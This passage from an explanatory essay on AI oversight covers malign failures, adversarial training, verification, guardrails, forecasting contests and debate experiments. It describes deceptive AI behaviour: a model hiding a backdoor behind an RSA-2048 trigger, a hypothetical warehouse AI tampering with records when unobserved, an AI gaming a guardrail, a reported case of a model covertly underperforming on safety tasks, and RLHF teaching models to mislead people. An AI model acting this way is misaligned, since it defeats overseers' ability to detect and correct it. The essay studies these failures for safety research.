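One critic replied that this won't work for large tasks. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of nearly all its reasoning and can't be separated from the rest. Splitting the task into many small decisions protects against random errors, but a flaw in the AI's understanding could make many of those decisions go wrong together. The margin seems most useful for actions whose danger is visible in the action itself, such as giving one party sole control of the off switch,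 and much less useful for plans that are dangerous only in combination with many others.

### Malign and benign failures

In 2018 Christiano narrowed the aim further by separating two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, the AI can't handle a situation and performs badly. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a *malign* failure, the AI remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended.

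If a strange barcode makes the warehouse AI send a lorry into a river, the failure is benign, even if the driver dies. If the AI recognises the barcode as a sign that nobody is watching and takes over the records, the failure is malign. Christiano considers benign failures important, but doubts that developers can, or need to, eliminate them in every situation. He worries more about malign failures because they consistently work against what people want and can threaten everyone without any other dangerous technology.

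The boundary is not always clear. Suppose an AI predicts what people want and then searches for the plan that best satisfies its prediction. A small error in the prediction is an ordinary mistake, but a powerful search would exploit it as thoroughly as an AI with hostile goals would. Christiano hoped the boundary would be sharper for *corrigible* AI, which helps people correct it and stay in control, than for AI that tries to find the best possible action. He called this hope highly speculative.

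Shah at first thought corrigibility might make the theory unnecessary, since even a fairly weak corrigible agent should know enough to avoid catastrophes. But an agent can appear corrigible in training and pursue something else afterwards. Shah accepted that developers can't know an agent is corrigible without protection against rare failures.

A similar division now appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes one for an AI agent that writes product code for a company called RobotCorp. Leaving aside harm from malicious people, the case allows a 1 in 20,000 chance of unacceptable harm, with 1 in 40,000 for scheming by the agent and 1 in 40,000 for mistakes. These equal shares are targets, not estimates, and a separate safety case has to address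 the mistakes.

### Three ways to prevent malign failures

Christiano listed three approaches to ensuring that a model never fails malignly. He thought each was very difficult, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with present methods might be impossible.

The adversarial game is the most direct approach. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried a version on a language model that had to avoid injuries in the text it wrote. The basic problem is that an adversary can miss failures. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 25th would then take just over a year and the 30th about 34 years, while a widely used AI would meet far more situations than its developers could search. Shah said the adversary has to find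 every way the agent could fail, because the agent only has to stumble on one. He thought an adversary with enough information about the agent might find them all, but that it would be very hard to know that it had.

A deceptive model can make the search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour practically impossible. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could behave perfectly until it sees two numbers that multiply to give RSA-2048. The model can easily check this, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the trigger. Christiano relies on checking being easier than producing to help overseers, but in this case it helps the model avoid detection.

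To fix this, Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe a situation without producing it. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" would count as an attack if an overseer could work out that the model would misbehave on such an input. The descriptions need limits, because no model could pass a test such as "an input that would make you want to kill everyone". Hubinger replaces these limits with a probability. For each description, he multiplies the chance that the situation will arise in deployment by the chance that the model would then behave unacceptably, so unlikely situations count for little. But the overseer now has to predict which situations will arise and how the model would act in cases that nobody can test.

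*Verification*, the second approach, means proving that no input leads to a catastrophe. AI can now write enormous proofs, but developers still have to state what they want to prove about their model. Christiano's suggestions include building a slow, trustworthy model of the overseer, then proving that a faster AI never does anything the slow model would call catastrophic. Shah objected that most verification methods assume they can consult the specification quickly and as often as they like, which would take a huge amount of computation here. Christiano answered that the overhead might be modest if the property was easy to satisfy and the task itself took up most of the model's abilities. Shah agreed that the overhead was not always an obstacle.

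The last approach is *transparency*, which means examining the model's internal reasoning. Christiano imagines aliens who take people from a simulation and train them to solve mathematical problems. The people always cooperate, so tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. The aliens might discover by looking inside the people's heads that they cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a way to escape.

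Christiano thinks transparency is more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. Gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance in training, so the parts that can plan cleverly must do something during training. For example, a warehouse AI that could outmanoeuvre its overseers would probably use some of the same planning machinery to schedule lorries. Developers can study that machinery even if the dangerous situation never arises. A benign failure, such as an error caused by a strange barcode, may give them nothing to study before it happens.

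Shah first took this to mean that models can't act intelligently outside training, which he doubted. Christiano clarified that he meant only the weaker claim about where intelligence comes from. Shah still thought transparency would make models safer but not guarantee safety, because developers can't be sure their tools reveal every possible failure in a form they understand. Training against such tools can also hide failures, so Christiano advised developers with any doubts about their methods to treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

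He expected all three approaches to work much better if the overseer was considerably smarter than the model. So every known way of achieving robustness depends on good evaluation, even though the two are separate tasks.

### Asking for help while acting

Christiano's agent has to act without consulting anyone. Later work relaxes this. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let an agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts. If μₜ is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, its chance of getting through all T steps is

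μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every step without catastrophe minus the agent's own chance. A total loss of √T over T decisions is good enough when stakes are low, but it amounts to 1,000 over a million decisions, which is too much if each unit is a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

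The theory assumes that a mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, following the advice for one in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L. Even then, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of cases is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. But if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero. The original model multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that adding up the losses instead measures the total irreversible damage.

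This is a strong result about robustness, but it makes the agent only about as safe as its mentor. A mentor who would approve the access rules can't teach the agent to reject them.

### Putting an upper limit on the probability of harm

A computer program could check an AI's proposed actions faster than a person could. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a *guardrail* that rejects an action if its probability of harm might be too high. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. If the guardrail averaged the members' predictions, the members who are wrong could outweigh the one who is right. It is safer to follow the most worried member whose theory is still plausible given the evidence.

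Suppose the guardrail is considering three theories about the access rules:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of losing control if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will keep a working master key | 70% | 0.1% |
| The master key will work until the next update | 25% | 2% |
| Only the AI will be able to use the key | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of losing control is about 3.6%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would approve the plan. The cautious method ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among those it keeps. With α at 0.1, it drops the last theory, estimates a 2% chance and approves the plan. With α at 0.04, it keeps all three, estimates 60% and rejects the plan.

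Bengio and colleagues prove that the true probability of harm stays at or below this estimate at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability. If the three theories started out equally likely, the guarantee holds about 70% of the time with an α of 0.1 and about 88% of the time with an α of 0.04. Lowering α therefore makes the guarantee more certain but causes more plans to be rejected. The proof also requires the true theory to be among those considered.

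One theory might define "harm" as something bad happening, and another as the records showing something bad. While the records are accurate, no evidence can separate the two. After the first successful tampering with the records, the evidence favours the wrong theory, because it comes from those records. But with a small enough α, the cautious method very probably keeps both theories until then. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt, whereas a penalty in training can't be applied until somebody discovers an attempt.

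Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns and dies if a reward exceeds a limit. In 10,000 games for each setting, very cautious guardrails prevented most deaths but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. Even a guardrail that had the true probabilities allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of death.

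*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They judge harm by what one could anticipate from the available evidence, and by how much releasing an answer raises the probability of harm compared with withholding it. This deals with Shah's objection, because a meteorite strike that no one could have foreseen would not count against the system.

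The paper sets one limit for each answer and another for the system's whole period of use, because many small risks can combine. If each answer raised the logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01 and these increases added up, a thousand answers would multiply the odds by about 22,000. The paper leaves open how to divide the overall limit among the answers.

Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor to C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards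 a predictor for the effects of its answers. They have not measured either number for a real system, so developers would still need to establish that C × R is small enough.

The theorem covers malign failures within the predictor, but not errors caused by too little data or computing power. The paper concedes that it only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. The theorem also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would be false for an AI already running something people depended on.

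A guardrail still has to be robust, because the AI proposing the plans may learn to find cases where the guardrail underestimates harm. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. The guardrail would then have to be reliable on rare and unfamiliar plans that another AI has selected to get past it.

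## Contests between people and AI at predicting results

Foresight rewards, catastrophe oracles and guardrails all depend on predicting what an action will do. Researchers can measure how well people and models predict by giving both the same questions, with answers that are withheld or not yet known, and scoring their forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the warehouse will receive more complaints next month than this month. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if complaints rise and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

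Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who correctly believes that the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

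Some results instead use a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale where 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, so a forecaster who gives the right answer a probability of 70% every time scores 70.

### World events

The best-known contest is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions come from templates applied to data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already put a probability on the answer. These questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

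In an early contest, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 200 questions to language models, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasting. The superforecasters comfortably beat the best model, by far more than chance would explain. They still led in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a lead of 0.017, or about a year of progress at the models' recent pace. The institute extrapolated that models would draw level on the data-series questions in June 2026 and overall in November 2026.

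Models caught up with superforecasters on the data-series questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had also overtaken the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* shows the superforecaster median still first overall, at 69.3 on the Brier Index, and Lightning Rod's own model fourth, at 67.7.

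The institute called several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would still fall at least this far behind about 41% of the time by chance. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so the evidence that they matched the superforecasters is weaker.

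A bigger weakness is that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was, and the institute says this adjustment grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Early rankings can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the drop is on record. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard. The institute's own checks suggest that early rankings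 are fairly stable, and it expects many of the 17 to stay above the superforecasters.

On market questions, forecasters also see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 ForecastBench forecasters and found that 442 did worse than the price they started with. None reliably beat it, though a Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity between people and AI on these questions may therefore mean mostly that neither adds much to the market price. An overseer judging a new tracking system for a warehouse has no market price to start from.

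Metaculus, a forecasting site, has run contests in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions in the same season. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four, and the professionals won them all. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Only the −8.9 could easily be due to luck. These contests compare people and bots more cleanly than ForecastBench now does, but the last one took place a year before Cassi's result. The best AI forecasters are probably close to the best people by now, and finding out which are ahead would require a contest on shared questions.

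### Scientific and AI research

AI won an early contest in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed people and language models two versions of a paper's abstract, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. Each abstract already stated a finding, so the people and models only had to recognise a plausible finding rather than come up with one.

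*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used questions closer to a decision that someone might face. Each question described a research goal, a set of benchmarks and two competing ideas, and the forecaster had to say which idea had worked better. General-purpose models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. On questions about language processing, experts scored 48.9%, also no better than guessing, while a model that the researchers had trained on past results scored 64.4%. The researchers also tested it on unpublished projects, whose results it could not have memorised.

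The paper attributes the general-purpose models' failure to poor elicitation, meaning that they already had the ability but nobody had drawn it out. Training may also have taught the model something new, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the model improved because it had thousands of past experiments to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small trained models match or beat frontier models at predicting results from public leaderboards.

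That paper suggests using such predictors as reward models for AI agents that think up research ideas, which would be a form of foresight reward. The researchers had not yet shown how well this works in practice. A predictor that picks the better of two ideas from old papers may do much worse once an agent has learned to produce ideas that the predictor rates highly.

### Choosing which experiments to run

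Scientists also use prediction to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each contestant, either a person or a model, proposed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A separate AI, the same one for every contestant, ran the experiments and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

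Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

The main measure is how much computing a contestant needs to reach a given score. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the best expert finishes with after 40, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, so it could match 40 hours of the expert's experiments in about 17. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

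Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The models won without unusual ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Most of the more efficient runs combined known methods. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored gains smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

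These models were working towards a reliable score that they could not easily corrupt, which matters for oversight. A hidden test set decided the final result, and monitors read the messages passing in both directions. An auditor checked each run for cheating afterwards and found none in the newest models' final submissions. The warehouse developers have no equivalent of the hidden test set if the AI's own software records the delivery times.

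On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the models' access to the score. The models knew their work would be graded but not how, and had no graded examples to practise on. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score available, so these figures may understate how well the models compare with people. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 made most of its tests from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

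### Judging safety research

Researchers can't always wait for an experiment to settle which proposal was better. In AI safety research, a proposal's benefit may depend on risks from systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each of 92 pairs, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

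The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 can only narrowly be distinguished from a coin toss, and most of the other models cannot be distinguished from one.

TasteVal and TASTE define correctness differently, so their results don't establish that models are good at choosing experiments and bad at judging safety research. In TasteVal, an experiment succeeds if it raises the measured score, whatever anyone thought of it beforehand. TASTE instead marks a choice correct if it matches an expert's opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose points when it disagreed with them.

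The experts also disagreed with one another. Baig and colleagues asked them to score proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. For proposals answering the same research question, the scores of researchers from outside the pair gave the same preference this often:

| Preferences counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
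| Those held with strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Discussion helped only when the researchers were also confident. The 77% comes from a further subset of pairs, those whose scores differed by at least two points. A stricter calculation, which counts only pairs that some other researcher scored in full, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. So across ordinary proposals, knowing one expert's preference barely helps predict another's. If developers used such preferences as a foresight reward for an AI safety researcher, much of the reward would depend on which expert graded the proposals.

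A commenter on *TASTE* objected that only the researchers, not the models, could discuss their answers. Baig replied that varying how long a model reasons is a fairer way to let it reconsider its answers. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest.

Much of Fable 5's trouble came from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same research question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, and 60% overall, so it must have chosen correctly in only about a quarter of the 18. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

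Newer models have not done better. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that, with a shortcut removed from the test, scores have declined over time and fallen below chance, with the largest decline in OpenAI's models. He suggested that the models might have a different philosophy of research from the people who supplied the answers. That would explain scores below chance, because a model that reliably picks the "wrong" proposal must be responding to some real difference between the proposals. With 92 pairs, though, a score slightly below 50% could also be bad luck.

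Reluctance is another possible cause. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi describes an OpenAI experiment with coding tasks that were matched except for their apparent purpose. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden criteria when the tasks looked like work on AI capabilities and about 10% when they looked like safety research. An OpenAI researcher thought the model might find safety tasks suspicious and had no evidence that it was holding back strategically. Choosing between two proposals is a different task, so this result is only a reason for caution in assuming that a model's answers in a contest are the best it could give.

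### When an AI chooses the question

The warehouse AI's forecast of reported delivery times would have scored well in a contest, although it misled the overseer about the parcels. Contest organisers guard against this by choosing the questions themselves and taking the answers from a source that the forecasters don't control.

Contest questions also aren't chosen to exploit forecasters' mistakes. Suppose an overseer judges many plans, each with a true 50% chance of success, and rates half of them at 60% and the other half at 40%. By the formula above, these mistakes add only 0.01 to the overseer's Brier score, half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. The forecasts are right on average, but an AI that selects plans to get approval will propose only those rated at 60%, so the overseer will be too optimistic about every proposal. If the AI can search for larger mistakes, the contest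 score will be an even poorer guide to the overseer's accuracy on the AI's proposals.

Underestimating the risk of a rare disaster barely worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. If a plan has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected score is worse than for a forecast of 2% by (0.02 − 0.001)², or less than 0.0004. A forecaster could underestimate every such risk twentyfold and still rank near the top of ForecastBench.

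Few contest questions are about something the forecaster could do. A superforecaster who predicts a share price or an election usually can't change it. An overseer must compare what will happen if a plan goes ahead with what will happen if it doesn't, and sees only one of those outcomes.

TasteVal includes a test that comes closer. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed in the main contest. Each model saw a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same run. A forecast's error is the size of its miss divided by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. For example, a two-point miss would have an error of 0.5 if scores had typically changed by four points.

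Repeating the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61. Because identical experiments vary randomly, no forecaster could get below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two figures, and if the present trend continued, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. No people made forecasts, so this part of TasteVal does not show whether an expert could have predicted the results as well as the models did.

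In another part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer while its experiments ran. It often wrote numerical predictions for its own experiments and set conditions for stopping them early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. An overseer could ask for predictions like these before approving an action and check them afterwards, as long as the results arrive soon enough and the AI cannot edit them.

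## Experiments in which people judge AI work with and without AI help

In the forecasting contests, people and models worked separately. Overseers would have AI helpers, so we need to know how well they judge with that help. Researchers have measured this by having people judge AI work with and without AI help.

In most of these experiments, researchers choose questions whose answers they know and recruit judges who lack knowledge needed to answer them, such as the contents of a text they aren't allowed to read or training in surgery. The AI has this knowledge. If judges score 60% alone, 75% with AI help, and 90% with the missing knowledge, the help has closed half the gap.

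The help may be a critique, in which a model points out flaws in a piece of work. It may also be a debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, or consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In the standard version, researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusted the adviser would be right only half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI, where a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

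### Debates about stories the judges could not read

In the earliest experiments, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later reported that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters, who were human, could quote from a story hidden from the judge. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the researchers had hired half of New York University's debate team.

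*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, which only the debaters could read. Debates lasted three rounds, and a tool marked every quotation that really appeared in the story. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, who made 953 judgements in the main test.

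People choosing between two answers were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Readers who could see the story had scored 89% on a similar set of questions, but Khan and colleagues kept only the clearest questions for their experiment and would expect readers to score higher on those. Debate therefore closed most of the gap between people without help and readers with the story. AI judges also improved, from 48% without help to 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate.

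Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this made judgments more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Added persuasiveness helped an adviser most when it was defending a wrong answer, whereas in a debate it helped the side with the correct answer more. If the same is true of training, developers could reward debaters for winning even when the developers don't know the right answers.

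The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In consultancy, their most common mistake was failing to get the important quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply those quotations without being asked. Letting judges ask questions during a debate did not improve their accuracy.

These results depend on the quotation tool. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not detect it. The judges also lacked only information and could follow the debaters' reasoning, whereas people overseeing a much more capable AI may not be able to follow its reasoning.

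### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Khan and colleagues' judges had little reason to favour either answer before a debate, but overseers often already have opinions about a proposal. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy on the Covid-19 claims by up to 15.2%. Sceptics who began by misjudging claims improved less, by 4.7%.

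Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The judges chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

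Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount with debate, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing. After a debate, 53 of 92 judges were correct, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, and so could 53 correct guesses out of 92. The experiment is better evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it reliably leads people to the truth.

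Combining several judges' answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident answers, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Accuracy also rose with judges' confidence. Of the judges who had read a debate, including those who would later discuss it, 61.3% were correct. Among those who were at least 75% confident, the figure was 74.0%. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern. Judgements made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of their questions and were correct 94% of the time. Sending back plans that an overseer is unsure about should therefore prevent many mistakes, but not those the overseer makes confidently.

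Developers would like to use AI judges because people are slow and expensive, but debate helps AI judges less consistently than it helps people. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had already compared debate with consultancy and with AI judges answering alone. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

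Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *When does debate help a weak judge*. On code, logic and mathematics, they found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain ability level. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that later rebuttals added almost nothing. They advise developers to check that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge doesn't simply believe a critique but uses it to check the work.

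AI advisers may not need to compete to help a judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement, and AI judges were more accurate with this method than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

### When the AI is usually right

Trusting an adviser who is wrong half the time is a bad strategy. Real AI systems are right more often than that, and people know it. Open consultancy, in which the AI gives the answer it considers correct, is therefore a harder comparison. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time, so oversight adds something only if the judge does better.

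Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was correct 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. Participants with the suggestions were correct 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. On average, neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without research.

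The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many participants found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as confirmation. This was partly because GPT-4's suggestions were not very good. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

A preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model had a similar result. The model alone scored 75%. People who talked to it scored 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%.

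Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns talking to the model than those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they had not talked to it at all. This suggests that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

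That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they score 20% + 40% = 60%. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the 20% they know and accepts the model's answer to everything else, the pair scores 20% + 60% = 80%. That is higher than either would score alone, but the person has caught no errors on questions they couldn't already answer. The pair's advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

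Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method beat open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Carro and colleagues' experiment is not such a test, because they assigned the adviser its answer.

### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

People can improve on the judgments of a more accurate AI by taking over the cases where it is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's vote for those sentences produced about 30 more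 correct judgments and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried ten kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. They did better when they saw only its search results and selected evidence, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But as people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm.

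This is a rare case in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone. The result depended on the AI's confidence being a fairly good guide to when it was wrong, and on evidence from independent websites. An overseer may not have either of these. A deceptive warehouse AI could misreport its confidence and tamper with the evidence.

A model's critiques can be useful even when people who use them do no better than the model alone. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find mistakes in code, outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform it.

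For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. The main result, as reported in the survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), is that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review of each paper. But a single criticism from GPT-5.2 was less likely to be correct than one from a human reviewer. An overseer with such a critic would see more of the important problems but also have to rule out more false alarms. The study measured the quality of the criticisms, so it does not show whether people who read them would judge the papers better.

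### Answers that became more convincing without becoming more correct

The experiments described so far kept the AI fixed and varied the help people received. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead varied the AI and gave people no help. It tested whether people judged a model's answers less accurately after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to earn people's approval.

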